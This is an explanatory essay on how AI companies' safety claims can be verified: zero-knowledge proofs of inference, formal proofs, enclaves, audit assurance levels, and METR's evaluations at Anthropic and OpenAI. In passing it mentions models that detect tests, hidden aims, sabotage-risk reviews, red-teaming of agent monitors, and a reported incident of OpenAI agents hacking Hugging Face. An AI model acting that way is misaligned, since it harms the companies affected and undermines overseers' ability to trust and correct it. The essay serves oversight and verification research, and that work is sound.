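A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a computation correctly without revealing secret inputs, in this case the model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company could prove a test score this way. The company publishes a digest of the weights, which commits it to one model without revealing the weights. It runs the test as usual, then generates a proof for each request that the model with that digest turns this request into this reply. Anyone can check the proofs on an ordinary computer. If a customer later doubts that a reply came from the same model, the company has to produce a proof for that reply too.

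Checking a computation can be much faster than repeating it. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, A and B, takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. Suppose the company says the answer is C. The hospital can then pick a random list *r* of 1,000 numbers and compare A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*, which takes three million multiplications. If each number in *r* can take a million values, a wrong C passes at most one time in a million. Running a language model consists largely of multiplications like this. Proof systems use related cryptographic checks that work while A, B and C stay hidden.

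For the company, though, producing the proof is far more work than running the model. In 2024 South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes, and a 219 GB key held in memory to prove one token from a language model with only 250,000 parameters. Proving has become much faster since then, although the figures depend heavily on the hardware and on what each system proves. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens from GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, on ordinary processors. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a newer GPU. Sable doesn't hide the weights, so for now it suits only models whose weights are already public. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares several published systems and finds proving times of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token.

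In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for provable inference that it built with EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second on one GPU.

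| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT (2024) | 250,000 | Machine with room for a 219 GB key | 2,781 seconds for one token |
| GPT-2 Small (2026) | 124 million | 32 processor threads | 104 seconds for 16 tokens |
| Qwen2.5 (2026, weights not hidden) | 32 billion | One recent GPU | About 0.02 seconds per token |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2026) | 400 billion, 17 billion active | One H100 GPU and 24 processor cores | About 0.01 seconds per token |

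At FlashProve's speed, the company could prove all 299 requests and replies, at 1,024 tokens each, in about 46 minutes. South and colleagues needed as long to prove one token from a model about a million times smaller. The company would first spend 39 minutes preparing its digest, which would then cover roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on a 24-thread processor, so the hospital would download 5.6 GB and spend 85 minutes checking all 299. A claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 would need 300,000 requests, which would take a month to prove on one GPU and two months to check on one processor, though both jobs are easy to split among machines.

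Proving every reply to customers would take much more computing. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as an ordinary system needs to process the same text. Customers could instead ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen replies, as South and colleagues suggest. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the GPU time. If the company secretly uses a cheaper model for one reply in twenty, checking 100 random replies would catch it more than 99% of the time.

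This only works if an honest company can always pass, and at present it can't. The quick check above needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve proves what an integer version of the model would write. But commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer version's top choices, and none matched at every token. A looser setting accepts some deviations but gives a weaker assurance.

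Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists other limits. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, much less than a coding agent needs. It works only with mixtures of experts, and the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. It also assumes that the model always picks its top-ranked token, while real services usually add some randomness. An agent whose top-ranked reply is always a refusal could pass all 299 requests and still occasionally comply when a customer asks. One advantage of the fixed choice is that the company can't repeat the test until it gets lucky, because the same requests always get the same replies.

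*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to prove replies computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The service runs unchanged and records its intermediate results. A prover then checks a random sample of steps, each against its own permitted rounding error, so errors don't build up from one step to the next. The proof also covers the company's hidden instructions to the model. Song tested the method on several models, but a complete proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

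At Song's default settings, a company could skip just under half of the work in every reply, or swap just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Song argues that the cheats companies would realistically use, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, spoil far more than half of the work. That is a reasonable answer to customers' worries about overcharging, but it is less reassuring for safety, because a few changed tokens could turn a refusal into an answer. Song's method isn't guaranteed to catch such small changes, and it doesn't yet cover separate safety filters.

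Other systems accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures zkLLM at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, and describes a protocol that commits to the same computation in about 6 milliseconds. The customer then checks only a small part of the computation and sees the few weights used in that part. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a random selection of layers and reaches 70 billion parameters, though that result comes from a single run.

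Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 16 to 131 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, but it proves a property of the finished model and does not cover the training steps that produced it.

The company also has to decide how much of the test to reveal. If it publishes a proof for every reply, rivals can train a copy of its model on those replies. South and colleagues describe a further proof that hides the replies and reveals only the score, but this makes the record less portable because nobody can use it for another purpose. Their example is a facial recognition system with good overall accuracy that works much better on white and male faces. Someone could discover this from all the results but not from the score alone.

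Marking is a problem for both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs. The coding agent's claim relies on the judgement of two human reviewers, which no proof covers. The company could show the reviewers the replies, or it could use a marking model and prove that the model ran correctly. That proof would be valid even if the model marked some replies wrongly.

*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it looked at offered zero-knowledge proofs of this kind, and rated the method as still needing research and development. FlashProve, published two months later, shows that the cost for large models is falling quickly, but Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact and has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services. The AViD report considers it already feasible, with current methods, to prove which version of a model is running. It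 also considers this useful to developers, who want to know if an insider has tampered with a model.

### Formal proofs

A formal proof can cover every possible case, including those that no tester thought of. Someone has to write both the specification and a mathematical description of the system. A person or an AI system then proves that the description meets the specification, and a checker, such as the one in the proof language Lean, confirms every step.

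Suppose the company wants to prove that the software around the coding agent never delivers a reply that has skipped the safety filter. Its first draft of the specification might be "the filter runs before every delivery". A program that filters a reply and then adds more text meets that specification. The company could tighten it to "every delivered reply is identical to a text that the filter approved". A program that never delivers anything meets this one, so the company also has to require that approved replies arrive. All three rules still allow the agent to write harmful code straight to a file on the user's computer. The checker would accept a correct proof that the software meets any of these drafts.

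Until recently, writing the proofs took the most work. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, found that an earlier version of Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person to manage the project. Anthropic has since used an internal model to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a program can check, which mathematicians had expected to take several years. According to SiliconANGLE, several dozen AI agents did it in 11 days with limited guidance from people, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way.

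Fermat's Last Theorem can be specified in one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed on this statement centuries before anyone proved it. There is no agreed one-line specification for a safe coding agent. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in writing the specification and showing that the mathematical description matches the software that runs.

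People who build proof systems already face both problems. Rahul Dalal of the cryptography company Succinct had Claude formalise the main theorems behind one of the company's tools. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, he considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but no substitute for peer review, in which experts can question the assumptions themselves. Anthropic used Lean to prove FlashProve's protocol sound, but warns that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code may not match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand. The fast checker that most people would use has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with the slower Lean version on every test proof.

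*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending formal proof from software to its effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof certificate showing that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The paper argues that once AI systems are as critical to safety as major infrastructure, they should meet standards at least as strict as those for such infrastructure, and that developers should have to supply the evidence.

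For a system that sets insulin doses in a hospital, the world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, including how much patients vary. The specification might limit the risk of dangerously low blood sugar to one in 100,000 per patient per day. A certificate would prove that the system keeps within this limit in every situation the equations allow. The hospital, its insurer and its regulator could each run the same checker on the same certificate, so the evidence would be highly portable. But if the doctors see a 1% chance that the equations leave out something important, such as another drug the patient takes, they can conclude only that the risk is below about 1%, because the certificate does not cover that case.

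Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to build tools for this approach. Its plan included a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within limits the gatekeeper could prove safe. The programme aimed at well-defined jobs such as balancing an electricity grid, which is a much easier place to start than a general-purpose assistant because engineers already have good equations for grids.

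A specification for a general-purpose model can improve safety without defining "safe" completely. It can forbid particular effects, such as sending data outside the hospital, and a model that never causes them is safer even if the list is incomplete. Proofs that are easy to produce also help people find mistakes in a specification. The company could ask an AI system to prove that its filter rule prevents anyone from adding text after the check, and a counterexample would reveal the gap before an attacker found it.

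The objections are stronger for the model itself. A hospital can use a program that searches its network for weak passwords to improve security, but an intruder can use the same program to attack it. A specification based only on the code can't distinguish these uses. To account for consequences, it would need a world model of who is asking, what permission they have and what they will do next, and nobody has equations for that. The company could choose a cruder rule, such as forbidding all code that connects to a network, but this would also forbid most of the programs customers want. A longer, subtler specification would reduce these problems, but fewer people could read it and judge whether it was right.

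For a general-purpose model, formal proof is most useful for the software that limits what the model can access. Such a proof does not cover the harm the model can do through the replies it is allowed to give.

### When a rival owns the hardware

Competing companies or governments might want this kind of evidence to support an agreement. The AViD report notes that OpenAI has suggested a coordinated slowdown at "critical junctures" in AI development, which would probably need cooperation between developers in several countries. Each developer would want proof that the others were keeping to the slowdown.

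Sealed hardware is weakest when the party with the most reason to cheat has the chips in its own building. The report concludes that signed statements from hardware inside a rival's data centre are probably not enough alone against a determined government. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because the checker doesn't have to trust any chip. But a proof that one computation took place doesn't show what other computations took place. An agreement to limit training requires evidence that no large training run is happening anywhere else, and neither method provides it.

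Some researchers at the workshop were therefore working on evidence from outside the computers. Sensors could record how much power the chips use, which gives a rough idea of what kind of work they are doing. The lack of detail can be useful, because a rival's inspectors would learn few commercial secrets. Another option is to log a model's inputs and outputs and rerun a sample elsewhere. The results may not match exactly, because a GPU that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different answer, but one team presented a prototype that deals with this problem. Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND proposed building on proofs that an operator has erased a chip's memory. According to the report, many of these techniques are not yet ready for use at scale.

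### Which claims each method can settle

| Claim about the coding agent | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Agent 4.1 wrote this reply" | Yes, if the model fits and the chip is sound | Yes, for an integer version of some models | No, because it doesn't record what ran |
| "It refused all 299 requests" | Yes, if software can do the marking | Yes, on the same condition | No |
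| "We fine-tuned it on this dataset" | With some probability, by rechecking a sample | Not yet for large models | No |
| "No reply skips the filter" | For replies that an enclave handled | For individual replies, if the proof includes the filter | Yes, for every reply, if the description matches the software |
| "Staff review every alert within an hour" | No | No | No |
| "It has no hidden aim" | No, but it can run and sign a test of the model's internal activity | No, though it could prove such a test's result | No, because nobody has a specification |

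The enclave's entry for hidden aims refers to the probes that Seth and Sankarapu recommend. These probes need access to the model's weights and internal activity. An enclave could run a tester's probe on the agent without revealing either to the tester.

All three methods can prove that a company ran a test as stated or that a system meets a written specification, but not that the test or specification was the right one. An enclave will sign the 299 refusals even if the requests are unrealistic or the agent detects that they are a test.

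## Producing evidence through independent auditors

An auditor has to check the coding agent company's claim that its staff review every alert within an hour, because no enclave or proof can verify it. The auditor could pick 59 alerts at random from the company's log. If staff opened all 59 within the hour, the auditor could report with 95% confidence that they miss the deadline on fewer than 5% of alerts. But the log would look the same if staff closed every alert without reading it, and it omits any suspicious activity that the system didn't flag. To check for these problems, the auditor has to interview the staff, or stage suspicious activity and see whether anyone notices.

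Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outsiders attack their monitoring systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, describes both exercises in its *Updates*. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

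Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one system can give a wrong impression of its developer. The coding agent's company might control the public agent tightly while its engineers use an internal version that can change any of the company's code. Or the company might protect its customers' accounts well but the agent's weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the agent with no filter.

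Auditors would look at the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. An undisclosed training run still uses chips, so it should leave a gap in the records of computing time. Meeting minutes and interviews can show whether managers followed the release checklist or skipped it because a rival was about to launch.

### From scope to publication

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. For each, the auditors would check the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. Existing audits cover much less. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a single argument, that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.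 Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels.

An audit's scope also depends on whether the company has claimed anything that an auditor can check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra points out that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. This objection is weaker for audits of whether a company followed its release procedure, which auditors can already check, than for audits of a model's hidden aims, which would rest mostly on the auditors' opinion.

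Next, the auditors and the company agree on how much access the auditors will get. Black-box access lets auditors send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. Auditors also need versions with the safeguards switched off, to see what would happen if the safeguards failed.

Companies worry about leaks, so auditors may have to use company laptops or work on site, as advisers do before a merger. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't observe. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors do and as Grossman's buyer does when a product's label is blank.

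At the second level, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests, attack the system in ways the company did not plan for, and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. They would also compare written policies with release records and with what staff tell them.

Before publication, the company can correct factual errors but not negotiate the conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. METR published one review of the version it first received and another that took the expected changes into account, with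 an appendix on the differences so that readers could see what Anthropic had changed after METR objected.

METR also judged the argument separately from the risk. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because there were no public reports of the model automating research in any important field.

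Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix many problems before auditors publish their report. That improves safety, but a company that was careless before the audit may then receive a favourable report. Customers would learn more if the report listed the problems the company had fixed.

The final report would state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would see all of it, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. A hospital, for example, might see the auditors' conclusions but not their reasoning. This makes an audit less portable than a zero-knowledge proof, which gives every reader the same evidence.

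### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's conclusion deserves more confidence after two years of unrestricted access than after three weeks of sending requests. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditors get | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
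| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Anything the company hides; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, computing records, safety cases, interviews | Sloppy practice; hand-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
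| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Elaborate deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods and cryptographic flaws that nobody knows about |

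For the coding agent, an AAL-1 auditor might write that three weeks of testing produced no sign that the agent can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The hospital could conclude that the agent has no obvious problem of that kind, provided the company told the auditors the truth. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's test results were reproducible and that it followed its own release procedure. The hospital would then rely much less on the company's word, although a determined fraud could still go undetected. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditors also look for fraud.

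An audit's AAL measures the auditors' confidence, not the company's safety. Auditors could conclude with great confidence in an AAL-3 audit that a company's safeguards are terrible. A company that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" without publishing the conclusion therefore tells its customers very little about its safety.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

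Brundage and colleagues did not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet. At AAL-3, auditors would need a complete account of the company's computing, backed by cryptographic evidence such as proof of training, which nobody can yet produce for the largest models. They would also need software that detects undisclosed training automatically. The company would have to be willing to let them watch major decisions as managers make them, and someone else would have to pay for the audit. An oversight body, which Brundage and colleagues were still urging governments to create, would receive the unredacted reports and inspect the audits.

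An AAL-4 audit has to convince people who assume the company is cheating and has plenty of money to do it. The auditors would need formally verified logging tools, chips that report what they are running, and permission to take some chips apart to look for tampering. Governments would probably have to take part, because rival states might use these audits to check each other's compliance with a treaty. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments started soon.

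### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The size of this speedup affects how quickly the risks from AI will grow, but outsiders can't easily measure it because most of the relevant research happens inside a few companies.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

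METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
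| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

METR suggested that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's own because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

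METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. In staff polls, employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

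### What a reader can still rely on

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks that might slow research down. METR acknowledged that the public now has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like.

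Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check. But he argued that publishing "a roadmap" would worsen the risks that METR worries about, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This argument is serious, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to publish.

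METR's agreement with Anthropic reduced the harm from these redactions by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing. Redactions on this scale were avoidable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

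The benchmark scores of released models are the easiest evidence to check, because anyone can test those models again, but they don't establish that AI progress is accelerating. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these scores would also fit a single jump in progress with Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation, but readers have to take those scores on trust.

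METR's companion review gives some reason for that trust, because it disagreed with Anthropic, its host. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it judged that the public report understated the acceleration, which it could find only by having both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

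thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which counts against a possible objection that METR was bound to find such a danger because it exists to study them. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

Readers have much less information about what caused the acceleration and how it will develop. The 80% figure is a guess based largely on evidence they can't see. METR found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic within 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

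The assessment lasted about as long as an AAL-2 audit but covered far less. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. Under the rule that Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing, readers should assume the result would have been unflattering unless Anthropic gives a good reason for dropping the check.

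### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside its companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same day to expand evaluators' access. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

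The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who controls publication. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic made concessions during the talks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work with access like that of employees.

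CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute the redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

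Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing what Anthropic's August report said about chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier would get more information and could publish without permission, subject to redactions. A customer who reads that outsiders have evaluated Anthropic's models should therefore find out which tier those evaluators were in.

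The companies also choose their evaluators, which gives an evaluator who wants to be invited back a reason to be lenient. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. More than 200 researchers signed a letter about evaluators' independence that autumn. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about limits on access and redactions.

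### The dismissals at OpenAI

Private interviews had just become pressing. Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had worked on the investigation, and Korbak had been the outside evaluators' main technical contact.

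The researchers gave their accounts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had said, verbally and without details, that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Korbak suspected that the real reason was months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had complained that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

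OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told reporters that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company as citing a "significant breach of trust". In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most outside commentators believed the researchers. But those commentators had not seen OpenAI's evidence, and METR declined to comment.

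The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job is to talk to evaluators can break a rule about confidential information, especially if nobody has written down what evaluators may hear. An outsider can't tell whether that happened here, or whether OpenAI applied the rule more strictly to people who had criticised it. The researchers warned that their dismissal was frightening former colleagues, and frightened staff are less likely to speak openly to evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers at the highest levels of assurance. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators would help at every level and also protect the company from real leaks.

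On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI assessing the company's safety case on covert subversion. The team will see selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access.

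Under its terms, Apollo can't publish anything that relies on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning and no document records it, Apollo can't publish the claim on the engineer's word alone. This rule guards against gossip and mistakes, but what staff remember is often the best available evidence of how a company makes decisions.

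### Finding enough auditors

METR finds it harder to get staff than money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would pay for around seventy AAL-2 audits at $1 million each if it did nothing else. It has six people inside Anthropic and has also agreed to work at OpenAI, so two of the leading developers depend partly on the same small organisation. A full audit needs specialists in security, biology and corporate governance as well as AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire subcontractors for the skills it lacks.

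Auditors also have to return to check fixes. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses in its monitoring that affected working systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. Greater access also makes auditors more attractive to thieves. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

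AAL-2 calls for accredited auditors, but Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation scheme. The UK government announced plans in 2025 to build an assurance profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for auditors. In January 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a framework for conducting third-party assurance, along with early tests of it on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. Both tools are much simpler to audit than a frontier developer, but most organisations that buy AI need audits of tools like these.

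## Packaging the evidence and keeping it current

A hospital that wants to buy the coding agent needs the evidence in a form its software can read, and its insurer may want to read the same file. Both also need to know when to stop relying on the evidence, because the company may release a new version of the agent every week.

Suppose an outside testing firm sends the agent the 299 requests and finds no failures. The firm could issue this record:

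| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Format | in-toto statement, version 1 |
| Subject | Agent 4.1, with digests of the model, its instructions, its safety filter and its settings |
| Kind of statement | Refusal test |
| Test set | Digests of the 299 requests and the marking guide |
| Test conditions | Single requests in English, one attempt each |
| Permitted use | Staff programmers, on a network with no route to patient records |
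| Result | 0 failures in 299 |
| Policy | Digest of version 7 of the pass mark: below 1%, at 95% confidence |
| Full report | Digest of the confidential report |
| Signer | The testing firm |
| Dates | Tested 1 December 2026, expires 1 June 2027 |

The first three rows follow in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a format for statements about software. It requires a list of subjects, each with a digest, and a label for the kind of statement. The format leaves the rest open, so testers and customers still have to agree on what a refusal test must report.

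The subject row links the result to a particular version. The hospital's software can compute digests of any files the company supplies, such as the filter and the settings, and compare them with the record. The model stays on the company's computers, so checking it requires sealed hardware or a cryptographic proof. A digest also doesn't measure the size of a change, because correcting a typo in the instructions alters it as completely as rewriting them would.

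The test-set row lets the firm keep its requests secret but not swap them later without detection. If a regulator asks to see the requests, it can compute their digest and check that it matches the record. The policy row does the same for the pass mark. If the firm later relaxes the limit to 2%, the new policy will have a different digest.

### What a signature proves

The firm's software computes a digest of the record and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Sentry* (2025), which presents a way to authenticate machine-learning files, describes how the in-toto statement sits inside an envelope that holds the signature, and how the envelope sits inside a bundle with the material needed to check the signature, such as certificates that identify the signer. The signer can also enter the signature in a transparency log, a public list that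 people can add to but not alter.

As with any attestation, a valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that a signature also neither shows that the record is complete nor stops anyone from deleting it. The hospital's software would therefore accept the refusal record even if the firm had marked the replies carelessly or the company had deleted four earlier records with worse results.

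A signature is also trustworthy only if the signing key stays secret. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that trains a model on a shared platform and produces a signed list of everything that went into it. A customer can upload the list to check its signature and layout, then upload a dataset or model file to check that its digest matches the one listed. But the platform signs everything with one key, so anyone who stole it could forge a record for any model on the platform.

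Sigstore, a signing service that many open-source projects use, reduces this risk. It issues short-lived keys and ties each one to an identity the signer already has, such as an email account. The hospital then doesn't have to collect public keys from every testing firm, but it still has to decide whose signatures to accept.

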